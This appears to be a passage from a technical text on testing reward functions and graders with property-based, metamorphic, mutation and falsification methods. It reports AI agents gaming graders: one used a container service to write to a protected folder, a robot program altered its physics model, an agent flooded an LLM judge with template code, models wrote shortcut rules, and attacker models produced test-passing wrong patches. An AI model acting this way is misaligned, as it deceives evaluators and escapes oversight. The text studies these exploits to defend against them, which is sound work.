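The static pass can't find a path that is missing from the task's files. In one run, the agent discovered that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container, and used the service to write to a protected folder. The service belonged to the evaluation platform, so no task file mentioned it, and only a record of the run could reveal what the agent did. The grader rejected the result, but every benchmark on that platform configuration has the same weakness.

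The formal model does not cover condition I7. An agent doesn't have to cross any boundary to exploit a grader that accepts wrong answers, so only an auditor using judgment can flag the run. Zheng and colleagues also measured how much exposure six standard isolation measures would remove. Running the grader in a separate environment removed the exposure for 82–95% of the affected tasks on each of I1 to I4. None of the six measures affected I5 or I7, which depend on how the grader interprets a result.

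BenchShield works only on tasks in one evaluation framework's format, and its recorder misses network traffic that bypasses the usual commands. BenchShield also treats all the roles in a multi-agent task as one untrusted agent unless the task's configuration separates them.

An agent can also exploit a grader through the submission it is allowed to write. In one task, the agent had to write a program that generated walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated two-legged robot. Its program changed the robot's physical model so that almost any movement would satisfy the grader. The recorded events looked normal because the agent had only written its own submission, and the physical model changed only when the grader ran it. A language-model auditor caught the exploit by reading the submission and its edit history.

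## Property-based and metamorphic tests of reward functions

Taint analysis can show that a variable may affect the reward, but not in which direction or by how much. A designer can find that out by running the reward program. An ordinary unit test runs it on one input and compares the result with an answer the programmer worked out beforehand, so it covers only cases the programmer thought of. In property-based testing, the programmer instead states a property, and a library chooses inputs to test it.

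Property-based testing began in 1999 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell. Hatfield-Dodds (2020), in *Falsify your Software*, recommends it for scientific code in Python, where the usual library is Hypothesis.

### Generated inputs and shrinking

A Hypothesis test for the example reward, in its unguarded form, needs only the declared input ranges and one assertion:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

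@given(v=st.floats(-3, 3), z=st.floats(0, 2),
       d=st.floats(0, 10), tau=st.floats(-50, 50))
def test_bound(v, z, d, tau):
    assert reward(v, z, d, tau) <= 10
```

Hypothesis calls this function repeatedly with different inputs. If it drew them uniformly, about one input in 1,400 would exceed the bound. A run of 200 tests would then find the fault only about one time in seven, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 4,100 tests. Hypothesis does better because it favours edge cases such as zero and the ends of a range, so it tries d = 0 early and the test fails at once. Hatfield-Dodds describes a new user whose code for converting coordinates failed only on singular matrices, which uniform sampling would almost never produce. Hypothesis found one promptly, although it has no built-in knowledge of matrices.

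Suppose the designer now excludes d = 0 from the range, and the next failure is v = 2.71, z = 1.93, d = 0.0062, tau = −13.4, with a reward of about 20.8. Hypothesis shrinks this input by trying simpler values and keeping each change that still makes the test fail. The test still fails when v, z and tau are all set to 0, with a reward of 16.1, but it passes when d is set to 1. The designer therefore receives an input in which only d is nonzero, which points to the closeness term.

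When a property sets a limit, shrinking can hide how far the reward exceeds it. The simplest failing input may exceed the limit only slightly, even if another input produces a reward of a million. Hypothesis's `target` function steers generation towards inputs that give larger values, which is a mild form of guided search.

Even a test with no assertion is useful, because it fails if the code crashes on any valid input. Hatfield-Dodds calls this the null property and describes it as "shockingly effective".

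### Relations between two runs

Metamorphic testing can check a reward function even when the designer does not know the right reward for a given state, as may happen with a twelve-joint robot. The test runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the result, runs the program again and compares the two results. In the example, reversing the sign of the torque must leave the reward unchanged, because the effort term depends on the square of the torque.

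Rounding complicates such comparisons. If a tester moves a robot and its goal by the same distance, the reward should stay the same. But a reward that calculates speed from two 32-bit positions can be wrong by 0.16 units of speed when the robot is 100,000 units from its starting point, as calculated earlier. With a weight of 2 per unit of speed, the rewards before and after the move may differ by 0.32. At 100 units, the difference is about 0.0003. A test with a tolerance of 0.001 therefore passes at 100 units and fails at 100,000, where the failure reflects a real loss of accuracy.

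A related technique, differential testing, gives the same input to two programs that should return the same output. One might be the fast tensor version of a reward and the other a slow version in plain Python. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong.

### A list of properties for reward code

The table pairs common properties of reward code with the recorded defects that each would have caught.

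| Property | Test | Recorded defect that it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Finite output | no valid input gives NaN or infinity | the NaN metric in the verifiers library |
| Stated bounds | the reward and each of its terms stay within their limits | none |
| Mirror symmetry | reflect the robot and swap its left and right limbs; same reward | none |
| Translation symmetry | move the robot and the goal together; same reward | none |
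| Independence of copies | a robot gets the same reward alone as among 4,096 others | none |
| Monotonicity in progress | same start, but the step ends nearer the goal; higher reward | Pusher, AntMaze |
| Response to each term's input | make the robot unhealthy, or increase its contact force; lower reward | healthy bonus in Ant and Humanoid, contact cost in Humanoid-v4 |
| Zero total over a closed loop | add up a shaping term along a path that returns to its start | CoastRunners |
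| Sign agreement | a good trajectory earns more than a bad one | flipped sign in 2019, AntMaze |

The comparisons for progress and for each term's input must be strict. Pusher's distance terms ignored the state after the physics step, so two runs that differed only in that state received equal rewards, and a test that allowed equal rewards would have passed. To test the healthy bonus, the tester could compare two Ant states that differ only in torso height, 0.5 and 0.1. The second is unhealthy, so its reward should be lower by 1, but before version 5 the two rewards were equal. The same test would fail on CartPole, where the equal rewards are intentional.

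Some of these tests must run the whole environment. In AntMaze, the reward formula was correct, but the code moved the goal before applying it. Tests of the reward function alone would have missed this, so the tester has to call the environment's step function. The tester also has to do this to catch the zero contact forces in Ant-v2 and v3, which came from the simulator.

For the closed loop, the exact value to expect depends on the discount factor. With potential-based shaping, where Φ is again the potential, the discounted total over a loop of T steps is

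(γᵀ − 1) · Φ(start)

This value is zero only without discounting, so the test should either set γ to 1 or compare the total with it. If γ is 1 and the potential is closeness, 0.1/d, a robot that walks from distance 1 to distance 0.5 and back receives 0.1 on the way in and −0.1 on the way out. If the reward gives the closeness itself at every step, as in the example, the robot receives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 per round trip. The test applies only to terms that the designer has declared are there to guide the agent, since a term that describes the goal itself may give reward on every step.

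None of the recorded defects broke a symmetry, but symmetry tests are worth having because they don't require anyone to calculate the correct reward. Most of the work is writing the reflection correctly. For a walking robot, the reflection has to swap the joints of the left and right legs and reverse sideways speeds, and a mistake in it makes the test fail on correct code. The test for independent copies is easier to write, and it would expose the tensor-shape error that inflates a sum over 4,096 robots, because that error disappears with only one robot.

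The guarded example, with max(d, 0.05) in the closeness term, passes the tests for finite output and bounds. It fails the last test in the table if the designer compares standing on the goal with running in circles. The copied news summaries would have passed every test in the table unless someone had thought to include copying as an example of bad behaviour.

### How many planted faults a test suite finds

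Mutation testing checks how well a test suite catches faults by adding them to the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. The suite "kills" a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails on it.

In the guarded example, changing the minus sign before the effort term to a plus raises the largest reward from 9 to 34, so the bound test kills that mutant almost at once. Changing `2*v` to `2+v` lowers the largest reward to 8, and the reward still rises with speed, so that mutant survives both the bound test and a test for monotonicity in speed. To kill it, the designer needs a more exact property, for example that one extra unit of speed adds 2 to the reward.

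*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied this method to reinforcement learning programs written in Scala. Some tests suit any environment, such as a check that every state of the system maps to something the learning algorithm can observe. Others are specific to one problem. For example, in a task where a car must brake before an obstacle, one test checks that braking never makes a forward-moving car go backwards. Ghaffari's *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the results for eight problems.

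| Problem | Tests | Mutants killed | Mutants that survived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 31 | 43 | 16 | 73% |
| Mountain Car | 20 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Braking Car | 17 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| Windy Grid | 17 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Cliff Walking | 13 | 31 | 1 | 97% |
| Simple Maze | 15 | 26 | 2 | 93% |
| Golf | 12 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| K-arm Bandit | 5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Together the suites killed 167 of 194 valid mutants, or 86%. The generic tests, which a programmer gets without writing anything new, killed almost half of all mutants on their own. The input generators for all the problems took only 68 lines of code.

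The two problems with the most complicated states had the lowest scores. Ghaffari attributes many of the surviving mutants to generators that produced no extreme values, and the fault in the example also lies at extreme values. Some mutants in the pumping problem changed conditions that choose between overlapping ranges of results, and no practical test could tell them from the original. The scores cover each environment's whole program, so they don't show how well the tests would do on rewards alone. They also don't show whether the tests would catch a reward with the wrong objective, like the one in CoastRunners, because the mutants are small changes to a correct program.

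The same suite includes a test of code that behaves randomly. One learning algorithm picks at random from all actions with probability ε, and otherwise picks the action it currently rates best. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it should pick a different action 7.5% of the time. The test runs the algorithm many times, estimates this share, and passes if 95% of the probability lies in a narrow interval around the right value. A designer could test a reward with deliberate noise in the same way, which would be useful because CrossHair can't analyse such code.

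### Altered answers as tests of graders

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a test for graders that starts from the known reference answer and changes it to produce right and wrong answers. The grader must accept changes that preserve the reference's meaning, such as writing 1/2 as 0.5, and reject changes that alter it. Nobody has to label the cases, and their number is the number of references times the number of changes times the number of graders. The study collected 307,420 verdicts from four grader implementations without a GPU.

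*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites, and that two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. One grader also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect, since it allows an error of 1 at 10,000. A test suite that used only small numbers would miss this error.

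Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its grader handled every conspicuous change correctly in initial tests, and concludes that such tests can overstate reliability. The paper's harder tests shift one number in the output by between 0.5 and 10 times the permitted tolerance. The grader must accept a shift of 0.99 times the tolerance and reject one of 1.01 times. The final audit used 1,200 cases from 100 tasks that had played no part in developing the tests, and the grader disagreed with the expected verdict on 9 of them.

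Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used altered runs to test a more complicated grader in *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta in which an agent handles messages, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. The grader compares every change the agent makes with a correct sequence of actions. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. The developers altered correct sequences in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked the grader's verdicts. Under the grader's rules, for instance, two independent actions may happen in either order, but a reply to the wrong email must fail.

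Froger and colleagues write that these checks "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered runs may not resemble what agents do, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The grader agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. A language model that judged the whole run from the same criteria agreed with 72% of the labels, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes.

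Training exposed a fault in an early version of the grader. In tasks that ended with a single message to the user, the agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated template code. The message contained nothing useful, but it overwhelmed the language model that judged the text, and the model accepted it. An extra check on the message's style stopped this. A test that altered a correct run would have revealed the fault only if someone had already thought of sending code to the judge.

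### Comparing a faulty grader with a strict one

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies differential testing to graders. Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short programs, and paired each with a strict one. The faulty arithmetic grader accepts the first matching number anywhere in the answer. The faulty tool-call grader checks only that the required fields are present, and the faulty program grader accepts a program that merely prints the expected result. A generator produced answers with known defects in ten runs with different random seeds.

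| Grader | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty grader | Accepted by the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates mainly reflect the choice of test answers, since Ray planted the faults and then wrote answers to trigger them. The step-by-step repairs are more useful. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic grader's wrongful acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, but a tighter numerical comparison removed them all. For tool calls, five further checks each removed some wrongful acceptances, and checking argument values removed the most.

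Ray also ran 100 arithmetic answers through math-verify, an open-source library for comparing mathematical answers. It accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right number in running text and counted as wrong only because they lacked the marker that Ray's strict grader requires. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would catch a wrong argument in a call it can parse.

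To see what an optimiser does with such faults, Ray had two simple learning methods choose among a fixed set of answer templates, using the grader's reward as feedback. One keeps and varies the highest-reward templates. The other adjusts the probability of each template, as a very small version of policy training. The strict grader decided which answers counted as correct.

| Method and task | Average reward from the faulty grader | Correct answers after training on the faulty grader | Correct answers after training on the strict grader |
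|---|---|---|---|
| Template search, arithmetic | 0.97 | 15% | 76% |
| Template search, tool calls | 1.00 | 15% | 79% |
| Policy gradient, arithmetic | 0.97 | 17% | 91% |
| Policy gradient, tool calls | 1.00 | 18% | 92% |

Someone who watched only the reward would have preferred the faulty graders. In a separate search, random trials found an exploit of the arithmetic grader within two attempts 94 times out of 100. The choice of templates explains that speed better than the search method does, because two random draws would succeed about 94% of the time if three quarters of the templates were exploits. Ray did not train a language model, which would choose from a far larger set of answers.

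### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied a metamorphic relation to the answers of trained models. Each puzzle lists some trains, their cars and which trains go east, and the model must write a logical rule that explains the pattern. If train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

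A grader that checks only whether a rule labels the given trains correctly will also accept "train0 goes east". To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but leave colours and other attributes alone, then apply the same rule to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, and count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

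Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced 368 shortcuts, GPT-5 mini produced 83 at high reasoning effort and none at low effort, and GPT-5 produced 4. Some shortcuts looked like proper rules but listed the names of individual cars. Models that had not trained with such graders produced none. However, Olmo 3, an open model that did train with them, also produced none in either of its two sizes, so the contrast is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

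Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary grader and one with a grader that renames the objects first. They then compared the rewards each copy earned under both graders. For the copy trained with the ordinary grader, the two rewards rose together until about step 250 and then separated, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the renaming grader. The experiment had only one run per grader, on one type of puzzle.

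Renaming doesn't catch every poor rule. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full combination of cars instead of its name, and that list would still work after renaming. So would a rule that fits the examples by coincidence.

### Who writes the properties

Hypothesis generates test inputs, but the programmer has to state what the code should do. According to Hypothesis' *properties*, a collection of articles by the project, newcomers often can't tell what the invariants of their own code are. In Symsim, the open-source test-bed for the Scala experiments, whoever adds an environment also writes its properties, each as a title and one true-or-false expression.

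Experts get properties wrong too. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, proposes the metamorphic property that multiplying the inputs of a softmax by a constant should leave its output approximately unchanged. But the softmax returns 0.27 and 0.73 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.12 and 0.88 for the inputs 0 and 2. Adding the same constant to every input does leave the output unchanged. A test of Hatfield-Dodds's property fails on correct code, so somebody investigates. A property that is too weak is harder to notice because its test passes.

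Language models can now write many of the tests. The agent in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) reads a function, its documentation and the code that calls it, and writes Hypothesis tests. Its instructions allow it to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code. This rule would allow a test of Ant's healthy bonus, which contradicted its documentation, but not a test that the boat in CoastRunners finishes the race, because that goal was not documented.

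*MR-Coupler* (2026) generates metamorphic tests for Java by looking for pairs of related methods. It produced valid tests for over 90% of its tasks and revealed 15 to 22 bugs, depending on the language model, compared with 4 to 7 for a simpler use of the same models. Only 7–8% of its tests revealed a bug. Language models can also write many defective tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which 61.9% of the repaired tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

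If one model writes both the reward and its properties, the same misunderstanding of the task can enter both, and the tests will still pass. For this reason, SpecGuard hides the tests from the agent that writes the specification. A reward designer could supply the sign-agreement pairs personally, since choosing the better of two behaviours takes little time and no programming.

### Untested inputs and training

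If a reward passes 4,100 tests on uniformly sampled inputs, a designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7 in 10,000 inputs sampled that way violate the property. This bound may not hold for the states seen in training, which are not drawn uniformly. In the unguarded example, uniform sampling puts the robot within 1/30 of the goal about once in 300 tests, but a policy that has learned to reach the goal may spend most of each episode there.

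Graders are subject to the same shift as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. They cite a language model grader that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That grader was not a program, and they found no direct measurement of the effect during training. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The properties in the table can be rerun in the same way, using states recorded during training instead of generated ones.

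## Searching for high reward with an optimiser

A property-based test draws most of its inputs without regard to how close earlier ones came to breaking the property. An optimiser uses that information to choose the next input. Engineers who test software-controlled physical systems, such as cars and aircraft, call this kind of search falsification. They state a requirement, simulate a run, calculate how close the run came to violating it, then adjust the inputs and simulate again. The search stops at the first violation or when it reaches a preset limit. It doesn't need the source code, so it also works on code that calls the native libraries that obstruct Mopsa and CrossHair.

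### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification tools take requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A formula is ordinarily either true or false for a run. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives rules for calculating a number instead, called robustness, which is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it.

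| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| a comparison, such as r ≤ 10 | the margin, here 10 − r |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the period |

For the requirement "the reward stays at or below 10 for the whole episode", with rₜ as the reward at step t, the rules give

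ρ = min over t of (10 − rₜ) = 10 − max over t of rₜ

Minimising ρ therefore means looking for the run with the highest single reward. Suppose the robot in the unguarded example runs upright through the goal at speed 3 with no torque. If a simulation step lasts 0.05 seconds, the robot moves 0.15 per step. These two runs differ only by a shift of 0.05 in position:

| Distances to the goal | Rewards | Robustness |
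|---|---|---|
| 0.32, 0.17, 0.02, 0.13 | 7.31, 7.59, 12.00, 7.77 | −2.00 |
| 0.37, 0.22, 0.07, 0.08 | 7.27, 7.45, 8.43, 8.25 | 1.57 |

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the sign always gives the right verdict unless the value is exactly zero, which leaves the question open. The size gives a margin, so any run whose rewards differ from those in the second row by less than 1.57 at every step also stays within the bound. For formulas with "or", the calculated number can understate the true margin.

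The same rules cover requirements about behaviour. A designer might require that a robot more than 1 unit from the goal never gets a reward above 3. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness at each step is the larger of 1 − d and 3 − r. For the robot that runs in circles ten units away and gets 7.01, the robustness is the larger of −9 and −4.01, which is −4.01, so the search reports a violation. An optimiser can therefore find highly rewarded wrong behaviour, provided the designer has specified which behaviour should get little reward.

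### Optimisers and tools

A search can't vary an input at every instant, so it sets the input at a few control points and interpolates between them. In a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a near miss with a robustness of 0.42. Full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and violates the requirement.

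The robustness of a simulated run usually has no usable formula, so the optimisers work from its values alone:

- Simulated annealing changes the current candidate at random and keeps any improvement. It sometimes keeps a worse candidate too, which lets it escape from dead ends, but it does so less and less often as the search goes on.
- CMA-ES draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them.
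- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries a point where the model predicts low robustness or is very uncertain. It suits simulations that take minutes or hours.

*S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011), one of the first widely used tools, is a Matlab toolbox that searches for runs of minimal robustness. Its Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, lets users add their own optimisers. Breach, another Matlab toolbox, also monitors requirements and infers them from a system's behaviour (Ernst, 2020, *ARCH-COMP 2020*).

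### Results from ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify such systems. In its falsification category, each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers replay many of the submitted inputs to confirm the violations. The table gives results from the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) for two requirements on the car and one on a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of ten, then the mean number of simulations in those trials.

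| Tool | Method | Speed at most 120 for 20 s | Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | Magnet settles after each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | random inputs | 0 | 10, 18.8 | 10, 277.2 |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 | 10, 83.4 | 10, 52.9 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5, 1,131.7 | 10, 13.7 | 10, 75.9 |
| ForeSee | tree search with CMA-ES | 8, 472.6 | 7, 52.4 | 10, 126.6 |
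| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10, 30.7 | 10, 20.7 | no entry |
| GLLMPro | GPT-5 proposes inputs | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 10, 158.2 |

The simulation budgets were not quite equal. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial, and Ψ-TaLiRo spread its 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for a model. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner.

Random inputs rarely violate the speed requirement because almost every throttle setting has to be high at once. Random testing tried up to 15,000 inputs over ten trials without finding a violation, which suggests that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 inputs violate the requirement. GPT-5 found a violation on its first attempt every time. To explain this kind of success, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared two prompts that asked GPT-5 nano to propose inputs. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, the model needed 25.2 simulations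 on average and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt also named the throttle, the brake and the speed limit, the model needed 1.4 on average and never failed.

Their tool, with the stronger GPT-5 mini, came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 entrants. It did worse than random inputs on the magnet, succeeding in one of ten runs with a cap of 100 simulations. It never found a violation of either of the two requirements about gear changes, because gears take only whole values and the robustness stays constant until a violation occurs.

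No 2026 entrant broke the requirement on a steam condenser, but that does not show the condenser is safe. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found a violation of the same requirement in all ten trials, after 45.1 simulations on average (Khandait, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025*). FReaK fits a fast, approximately linear substitute for the simulator and uses a solver to pick the most promising run. It did not take part in 2026.

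Even a statistical guarantee can mislead. Part-X, an optimiser within Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of all inputs violates a requirement. For one requirement on a line of five cars, it found no violation in ten trials, and its 95% interval for the share was zero to zero at the printed precision. CRLFal found a violation of the same requirement in eight of ten trials. The violating inputs probably take up almost none of the input space, but an optimiser can still reach them.

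### Searching a simulator's reward

To apply falsification to a simulator's reward, the designer lets the optimiser choose the robot's actions and scores each episode by its robustness. If the search starts only from states in which the environment can begin an episode, every violation it finds can be reached through some sequence of actions. By contrast, when a solver returns d = 0.02, the designer doesn't know whether the robot can reach that value. Random noise in the environment and variation in the physics engine can still change the outcome, so the designer should replay the actions a few times.

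An episode of 1,000 steps for a robot with twelve joints involves 12,000 numbers. Using ten control points per joint reduces this to 120, but the search then never tries fast, jerky movements and misses any fault that needs them. The search can also run far more simulations than the ARCH-COMP competition allows, because a simulator that runs 4,096 robots in parallel finishes more episodes in one batch than the competition permits in a whole trial. This favours methods that can use a whole batch, such as CMA-ES, over a language model that proposes one input at a time.

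The unguarded example is easy for an optimiser. At a distance of 5, another unit of speed adds 2 to the reward, while moving one unit closer adds only 0.005, so the search first learns to run upright at full speed. From then on only the distance matters:

| Distance d | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness at full speed | 2.9 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The robustness falls at every step towards the goal, and falls faster as the robot gets closer. This slope leads the search to the spike even though the zone above the bound is very small. At full speed the robot can jump over the zone between two steps, as in the second run above. But passing at 0.07 still gives a lower robustness than passing at 0.1, so the search can adjust the timing until a step lands inside the zone.

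The leftover debugging line that adds 1,000 for a single task number has no such slope. The robustness is the same for every other number, so an optimiser that can choose the task number gets no guidance from failed attempts and does no better than random testing. Rounding can also flatten a slope that exists mathematically. For example, if a reward includes the bonus 1000·exp(−(x/σ)²) and x is more than 5σ from zero, the bonus is below 0.00000002, and adding it to a reward of 7 in 32-bit arithmetic changes nothing.

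Following the slope can also lead the search the wrong way. If the robot has learned to run away from the goal and loses speed when it turns, a greedy search may never make it turn. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Sedwards, 2018) calls robustness only a heuristic score for this reason. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) reports that only 12 of 50 CMA-ES runs from random inputs found the counterexample after 2,500 simulations. When the researchers added another formula to the requirement, none of the runs succeeded, although the same input still violated the requirement.

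When a formula joins two properties with "and", its margin is the smaller of the two properties' margins. If a designer requires every reward to be at most 10 and the episode's total to be at most 10,000, a run may have margins of 3 and 200. The total is within 2% of its limit, but the search uses only the 3. ForeSee avoids this by choosing one part of the formula to measure at a time. A simpler remedy is to run a separate search for each property.

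NaN needs its own check, because a loop that stops when the robustness is below zero will continue past it.

Training a policy is the same kind of search, and CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to find violations. Training maximises the expected discounted return, whereas the falsifier looks for the highest reward on any one step, so training favours a spike that the robot can collect repeatedly. In the unguarded example, a robot standing upright 0.005 from the goal gets 21 per step, three times what it gets for running. Training also covers many more steps, about 41 million with 4,096 robots taking 10,000 steps each, compared with 1.5 million for a search of 1,500 episodes. If a search before training finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that training will find nothing.

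### Language models that search for wrong patches

A grader for coding tasks usually returns only pass or fail, so an optimiser can't tell whether a failed attempt was close to passing. A language model can instead use the task and the tests to guide its search. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used models in this way on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. A model instructed to cheat received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It could propose up to three patches that passed the tests without solving the issue.

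Rajan ran each patch in the task's own container and compared the passing ones with the reference fix, first by text and then by behaviour. To compare behaviour, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both the patch and the reference. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the issue |
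|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, mean of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the differences come from the attacker and what it could see. Each rate is a lower bound on the share of tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch that some attacker could find. Repeating the search raises the bound. The three runs in the second row each found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but together they found 35 of the 49.

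That bound applies to patches that behave differently from the reference, some of which may be valid alternatives. The last column is stricter, because it counts only differences on cases the issue describes. Most of the clear cheats recognised the test's particular inputs, names or circumstances and handled only those. The third row is closest to ordinary training, where the model doesn't see the reference fix, although a model in training gets far more than three attempts.

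Without the comparison with the reference fix, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6%, because its patches passed on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. Without the excerpt, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were also the reference fix, since the shortest way to pass a test is sometimes to fix the bug.

Rajan then found that 134 published systems had solved the hackable tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points. Most of that gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass in general. A modest difference remained after Rajan pooled the three runs and compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass.

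The tests had also let wrong patches into training data. Rajan examined 873 successful runs from a set that researchers had used to train a coding model. In 169 of them (19.4%), the patch gave a different answer from the reference on a case from the issue, and a model reviewer judged 60 (6.9% of all the runs) to be wrong fixes. Two independent model reviews put the rate of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled the cases. These rates are lower than the attack rates, as expected if most of the runs were honest attempts.

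### Repairing the tests

Finding a weak test suite was easier than repairing it. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the wrong patches and ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a pass or fail result, 65 failed, which is the 61.9% defect rate that Gupta and Joshi cite. Some of the failing tests imported a module from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

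A model acting as judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In a trial without the check against the reference fix, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Over four trials, execution could settle 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, and 31 were right. Execution also exposed two faults in Rajan's scripts that had raised no error. The scripts read attack patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, and they could apply half a patch and run the tests anyway.

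The later repairs worked better because a test counted only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data. On newer benchmarks, Sonnet 5.5 had one attempt at each task without seeing the tests and one with them. It found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had already spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. It managed this on 2 of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1.

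Graders for scientific tasks held up best against attack. An agent with an hour per task and instructions to try several lines of attack failed to exploit the grader in any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs in 780 ways, without using a language model, and ran them through the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that gave full reward when NaN replaced some of the answers. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding an exploit.

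## Inputs the code accepts and states the environment can reach

A search that runs the simulator reports only states the simulator has produced, whereas interval analysis and SMT solvers consider every input in the declared range. This keeps the computation low, and a proof for the whole range also covers every reachable state within it, but these tools warn about states that never occur. To remove those warnings, the designer needs a model of the simulator that shows which states the environment can reach.

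### A goal with a solid body

In the unguarded example, the reward exceeds 10 when an upright robot at full speed comes within 1/30 of the goal. If the goal is a solid post, and the collision shapes of the robot and the post keep d at 0.3 or more, the largest reachable reward is 6 + 1 + 0.1/0.3 = 7.33, so the bound of 10 holds. The warning about the division is a false alarm because d never reaches zero.

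Physics engines do not enforce such limits exactly. Many let two bodies overlap and then push them apart. A robot at speed 3 covers 0.15 in a step of 0.05 seconds, so it can be well inside the post before the engine corrects anything. Suppose the robot keeps driving at the post, and at the end of each step the engine removes a share k of the overlap p. The new overlap is then at most

p′ = (1 − k)(p + 0.15)

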